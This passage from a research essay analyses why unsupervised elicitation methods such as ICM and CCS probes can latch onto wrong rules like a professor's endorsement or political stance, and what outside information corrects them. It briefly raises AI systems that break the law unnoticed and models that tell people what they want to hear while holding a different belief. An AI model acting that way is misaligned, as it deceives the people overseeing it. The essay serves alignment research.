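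*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that performance was already low with balanced data because of salient features such as answer length, so imbalance was not the only cause. The dataset may also have made the task too easy. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could gain accuracy by detecting which commands the weaker model wrote.

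These results don't directly test prediction 2, that labels tend to collapse to a single answer unless something prevents it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method could label every item "True" and still rank them perfectly. Wen and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, in which they removed the contradiction rules from ICM. Without these rules, ICM almost always gave every comparison of chatbot responses the same label, as predicted. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where the results became only moderately worse, so the prediction mostly failed there.

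### Questions without a factual answer

A good method should report low confidence when a question has no correct answer, or none that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues tested this with the 70-billion-parameter model by mixing GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones to score low, and political claims to score in between.

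They measured relative confidence as the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths problems:

```
relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores
                      / variance of all scores, in an equal mixture
```

Relative confidence is 50% if the maths and political scores have the same distribution, and 91% if they have the same average but the maths scores have ten times the variance. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But relative confidence was below 60% for every unsupervised method and every method trained on easy labels.

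CCS separated the maths problems from the political claims, so its scores mostly reflected which dataset an item came from. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The four predictions don't cover questions without an answer, but the objectives give a reason to expect overconfidence on them. Mutual predictability and the CCS loss both penalise undecided answers, so a method scores better if it finds some rule that settles the question. In bootstrapping, the prompt also presents earlier political claims as simply true or false, which encourages the model to label later claims the same way.

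### How the results compare with the predictions

| Result | Prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ICM failed to discover a preference for poems about the sun | 1: unfamiliar concepts | Agrees, though the search may be responsible |
| Without contradiction rules, ICM usually gave all the chatbot comparisons one label, but seldom did so on TruthfulQA | 2: collapse to one answer | Mixed |
| The professor's endorsement did more harm than punctuation or tense | 3: more confident rival | Agrees, but without a separate measure of confidence |
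| Labels followed political stance when the prompt asked about factual correctness | 3 | Agrees for all methods except ensembles of PCA probes |
| Labels followed toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness | 3 | Agrees for most methods, but not for bootstrapping |
| Probes did well when every training claim was false | None | Not foreseen |
| Methods were overconfident about political value judgements | None | Not foreseen, though the objectives help explain it |

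According to Prediction 4, more unlabelled items won't correct a wrong rule. These experiments don't test that, because they changed the features and the balance of the data but not the number of items. Prediction 3 has the most support, but much of that comes from probes, while the theory is about labels in a prompt. Nobody has yet reported how often ICM follows the professor.

### Why a failure can go unnoticed

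Canavan and colleagues could measure each failure only because they had gold labels for the test items. A developer without gold labels would see only that the model's labels pass the contradiction check and predict one another well, which would also be true of labels that followed the professor.

Several routine choices also depend on gold labels. The CCS loss can't determine which of a probe's two groups is "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher test accuracy. Canavan and colleagues used gold labels in a similar way. Burns and colleagues describe a possible way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and", but didn't use it in their main results. Without such a method, a probe could separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still have its answers reversed.

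Choosing a prompt presents a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable prompts for TruthfulQA. Chinchilla's accuracy improved when the prompt told it to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. They knew which prompt was best only because they could check the answers.

Success on ordinary benchmarks can't replace such checks. Canavan and colleagues give the example of an unsupervised method used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could assemble a representative set of such cases with correct labels, so a detector that followed the wrong feature could appear to work until it missed a serious violation. A commenter on the 2025 post by Wen and colleagues raised a related case, in which a model can predict what people want to hear but has a different belief. The tests with a professor's answer only approximate this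 case, because the opinion is written in the prompt.

One partial check is to ask the model which rule it is using. Another commenter, who was replicating ICM, did this every 100 model calls. On TruthfulQA, the model described one group as factually correct or scientifically supported and the other as myths and misconceptions. On a set of moral dilemmas, it described the division as restraint versus assertiveness, which a developer looking for right and wrong might not have wanted. Such descriptions are easy to obtain and can expose an obviously mistaken rule. But experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that models can be poor at stating the rule behind a set of labels, and a model that labelled claims by what most educated people believe might well describe its rule as "factually correct".

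## What outside information picks out the intended task?

A model's own labels contain no information about what the designers want, so the designers have to supply it in another form. A logical rule excludes some labellings, a description of the task changes the prior, and correct labels add evidence. Each excludes some rivals to the intended task but not others, as the table shows for the running example. The last column covers a rule that labels every claim by what most people believe.

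| Outside information | Excludes "True" for everything? | Excludes the professor's endorsement? | Excludes popular belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different answers can't both be true | Yes | No | No |
| Labels must not change when the professor's answer does | No | Yes | No |
| A description of the task | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | Makes it slightly less likely |
| Gold labels | Yes | Yes, if the professor is sometimes wrong | Only where the labeller knows better than most people |

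### Logical constraints

Suppose the designers split each comparison in the running example into two claims, one for each solution. For item 1, the claims are that 22 rolls are left and that 12 are left. Marking every claim "True" would break the rule that two different answers can't both be true. The endorsement rule marks the professor's 22 "True" and 12 "False", which is consistent. On item 2 it marks £40 "True" and £28 "False", which is wrong but just as consistent.

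A constraint can rule out almost all labellings and still not single out the correct one. With 100 problems and two solutions each, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings. The rule leaves only about one in three trillion of them, but these include both the correct labelling and the endorsement labelling.

Constraints can also exclude correct labels. One TruthfulQA question asks for cities that get less rainfall than Boston, and many different answers are true, so a constraint that allowed only one true answer would exclude correct labels. For maths problems, Shrivastava and colleagues required solutions with the same final number to share a label. But the gold labels that Wen and colleagues used also depended on the working, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty steps could have a different gold label from a sound solution with the same number.

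When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction rules, ICM almost always collapsed to one label on the chatbot comparisons but seldom did so on TruthfulQA. They also found that removing the rules often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged and made the results more variable. They conclude from this that mutual predictability matters most, and suggest that it also enforces subtler kinds of consistency that simple rules can't express. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude otherwise, because consistency rules and bootstrapping contributed the most in their tests.

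The ablation supports constraints more strongly than Wen and colleagues' conclusion suggests. A developer without gold labels can't pick out the best run, so a method that sometimes collapses is much worse in practice than its best result indicates. If the ablation on TruthfulQA removed the consistency check, which leaked gold labels, the moderate drop in accuracy suggests that the leak had only a moderate effect.

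### Changes that should not affect the answer

A constraint can exclude the endorsement rule if it concerns something that the professor affects but the truth doesn't. For example, the designers could include each problem twice, with the professor giving one of the two answers the first time and the other the second time. The correct label is the same in both versions, but the endorsement label flips.

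Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) give a theory of constraints like this one in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They consider changes to an input that leave the ideal answer the same, such as a paraphrase. Their method looks at models that answer both versions identically and finds the one closest to the original model. They call such models "coherent", but "invariant" is clearer here because the coherence score of Qiu and colleagues measures a different property.

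With the earlier weights of 0.3 on correctness and 0.7 on endorsement, the model gives "True" on item 1 a probability of 0.935 when the professor says 22 and 0.305 when the professor says 12. If both versions are equally common and squared distance measures closeness, the closest invariant model gives the average, 0.62, to both. On item 2, where the correct label is "False", the average probability of "True" is 0.38. Averaging cancels the professor's influence and leaves only the influence of correctness, so the invariant model labels both items correctly, even though the original model put more than twice as much weight on endorsement.

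Mohri and colleagues prove that, if the ideal model is itself invariant:

```
distance(ideal, new) ≤ distance(ideal, original) − distance(new, original)
```

On item 1, the average squared distance from a model that is certain of "True" falls by 0.0992, from 0.2436 to 0.1444. This drop exactly equals the distance between the new model and the original.

The guarantee needs the set of permitted models to be convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of two permitted models always gives another permitted model. The set of predictions that a real network can produce may not be convex. The guarantee allows the ideal model to be slightly non-invariant, but with squared distance, the ideal model's distance from the nearest invariant model must be less than a quarter of the distance that the original model moves. With a finite sample of inputs, the general guarantee is weaker, because the method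 minimises the distance to the original model rather than the ideal one. Mohri and colleagues obtain a more direct result for measures such as squared distance.

The inequality holds for every invariant model in the permitted set, not only the ideal one, which limits its use for choosing between tasks. If the only change is a paraphrase, a model that always follows the professor is also invariant, so the method moves the original model closer to endorsement as well as to correctness. A model that already follows the professor completely wouldn't move at all. The designers need a change that alters the rival's answer but not the intended one, and they usually have to suspect the rival already to find one. Popular belief is harder to handle this way, because few edits to a claim would change what most people think of it without changing whether it is true.

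Mohri and colleagues also prove that any method with a similar guarantee must amount to this kind of projection. Their results are purely mathematical, and they don't test the approach on a language model.

### How much a description is worth

When the intended rule is a private preference, the obvious remedy is to describe it in the prompt. ICM failed to find the preference for poems about the sun because the only question in the prompt was which poem was better. Adding a sentence that described the preference would probably have been enough, but a rule against contradictory comparisons would have made no difference.

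Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure a description's value by how many extra demonstrations would reduce the model's error by the same amount. They treat the description as a prior with two properties. Specificity is how precisely it locates the task, and reliability is the probability that it concerns the right task.

In the mathematical model, a task consists of d unknown numbers. When little else is known about the task, a fully reliable description with precision c is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations. With five unknowns and a precision of 100, that is 106 demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that the description is irrelevant, its value falls to 4.7 demonstrations, and making it more specific hardly helps because the learner cannot yet tell whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations, the learner can check, and the same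 description is then worth another 83.5 demonstrations.

Nguyen and colleagues tested six language models on 200 tasks. Each prompt listed numbers scattered around a hidden mean, as demonstrations, and asked for the next number. Some prompts also described where the mean was likely to be. The most specific description was as precise as 36 demonstrations, and the table shows how many demonstrations it was worth to the models.

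| What the prompt said about the description | Ideal learner | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true precision | 34.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal | All five below a third of the ideal |
| A much lower precision | 13.7 | 11 to 14 for the same three | – |
| Its true precision, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 5.0 | GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal; Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two thirds | About 1 for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 |

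The second row shows that these models used the stated precision and didn't simply trust an accurate description. In the third row, nearly all of the description's value comes from checking it against the demonstrations. A learner that never changed its 90% trust in the description would gain only as much from it as from 0.3 demonstrations.

The results without reasoning are more relevant to self-labelling, because methods such as ICM read the probability of the next word directly. But the comparison is indirect, since the descriptions were exact numerical statements, which are very different from a phrase such as "more correct".

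An ordinary description of the task can be weak. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, asking about factual correctness didn't stop most methods from following political stance. In the professor test, the prompt asked which response was more correct, but it also contained the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number. Both prompts named the feature to judge but not the one to ignore. A sentence explaining that the professor's answers were random would address the competing feature directly, but Canavan and colleagues didn't try one.

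The scoring theory gives another reason a description may fail. If the description affects only the prior, its effect doesn't grow with the number of items the model labels. In the crossover example, a description that multiplied the prior odds of correctness over endorsement by 1,000 would move the crossover only from 31 items to 123.

Self-chosen labels can also lead a model to disregard a correct description. An ideal learner gives a description less weight when the demonstrations contradict it. This helps if the demonstrations are correct, but misleads the model if they are its own labels and follow the professor.

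### How many gold labels are enough?

By the earlier evidence-rate calculation, about three gold labels on problems the professor got wrong would usually be enough to identify the intended task if the prompt contained no other labels. More are needed when the model also chooses labels for many other items, because those labels favour whichever rule the model applies more confidently.

In the crossover example, each self-labelled item favours endorsement by 0.075 nats. A gold label on a problem that the professor got wrong favours correctness by ln(0.90/0.03), or 3.4 nats, so it offsets about 45 self-labelled items. The table shows how many gold labels it takes for the correct labelling to have the higher joint score.

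| Self-labelled items scored together | Gold labels on problems the professor got wrong | Gold labels on random problems, professor right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 449 |

The number of gold labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of self-labelled items and depends heavily on which problems have gold labels. If the professor were right 95% of the time, 1,000 self-labelled items would require about 730 gold labels on random problems, but still only 22 on problems the professor got wrong.

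The objective that Qiu and colleagues propose for combining gold labels with coherence behaves similarly:

```
score = accuracy on the N gold labels
        − √( [−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)] / 2N )
```

The second term penalises labellings that are hard to describe, and the penalty shrinks as the number of gold labels grows. With δ = 0.05 and a professor who is right half the time, correctness ranks above endorsement once there are about 4 random gold labels for 100 items, or about 113 for 1,000 items.

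These figures are for an ideal learner, and real models tend to need more. The gold labels also have to stay fixed. ICM's search can overwrite the labels it starts with, which may be why starting from gold labels hardly helped.

### Labels on easier problems

Gold labels may be available only for problems much easier than the ones that matter. Such labels exclude a rival only if it gets some of the easy problems wrong. Canavan and colleagues used true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. These statements contain no professor and no political stance, so the evidence rate against either rival is zero. They also do little to distinguish truth from popular belief, because people seldom share a misconception about which number is larger. Easy sums with a professor who is sometimes wrong would be a more useful training set for the running example.

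A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues reports from experience that training on easy examples doesn't work well if the hard ones are different enough.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to use unlabelled hard problems to find the features that are prominent in the model, and then use labels on easy problems to eliminate the spurious ones. In one of their two approaches, they trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard problems and ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones.

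The other was to combine 128 or 256 probes in an ensemble. The probes were either random directions in the model's activations or the main directions of variation found by PCA. Canavan and colleagues set the weights using either the easy labels or a consensus procedure:

- **Easy labels.** Each probe's weight depended on how well it ranked the easy statements. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 received about 20 times the weight of one that did no better than chance.
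- **Consensus.** The procedure added probes one at a time. It kept a probe's sign if the probe agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training items, and otherwise reversed it.

The consensus procedure uses no outside information about the intended task. It could still change which feature dominates, but nothing makes the new feature more likely to match the intended task.

The clearest success was the PCA ensembles' result on the political statements, but the same ensembles failed on the reader comments. The professor's endorsement also remained a problem, and rescaling the probes to give each equal influence made the results worse.

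The new methods did not solve the other problems either. On the malware task, with the larger model and almost entirely safe training examples, they all did worse than a probe trained on the easy labels alone, so adding the unlabelled data made the results worse. They also stayed overconfident about political value judgements. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique was reliable. They tested only probes in this way, so it remains open whether a few fixed gold labels would help ICM more.

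### Checking the model's interpretation

Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with a constitution, a written set of principles for an assistant. ICM would label which of two responses follows the constitution more closely, and those labels would be used to train a reward model and then the assistant. People would still have to check that the model interprets the constitution as they intended, perhaps with help from other models that point out flaws.

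The constitution would describe the intended task, and the human check would add evidence. Reviewers could check far fewer items than they would have to label for ordinary training. If the model's rule differs from the intended one on 5% of items, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one difference. If the rules differ on 1% of items, the same chance requires a sample of 299. But reviewers may not be able to tell that a difference comes from a different rule, since a model that has understood the task also makes mistakes.

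Reviewers would learn more from items designed to distinguish the intended reading from likely misreadings. To test whether the model takes "honest" to mean "true" or "widely believed", they could pair a correct answer with a confident statement of a common misconception. This works only for misconceptions that the reviewers don't share. A model that points out flaws could help if it can identify the misconception, but a copy of the model under review may have misread the constitution in the same way.

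Wen and colleagues have not tested the proposal. Their experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet used a single phrase, "more helpful, harmless, and honest", instead of a constitution. They did not measure whether people would notice that a model had adopted the wrong interpretation, or whether rewriting the constitution would then correct the model's labels.
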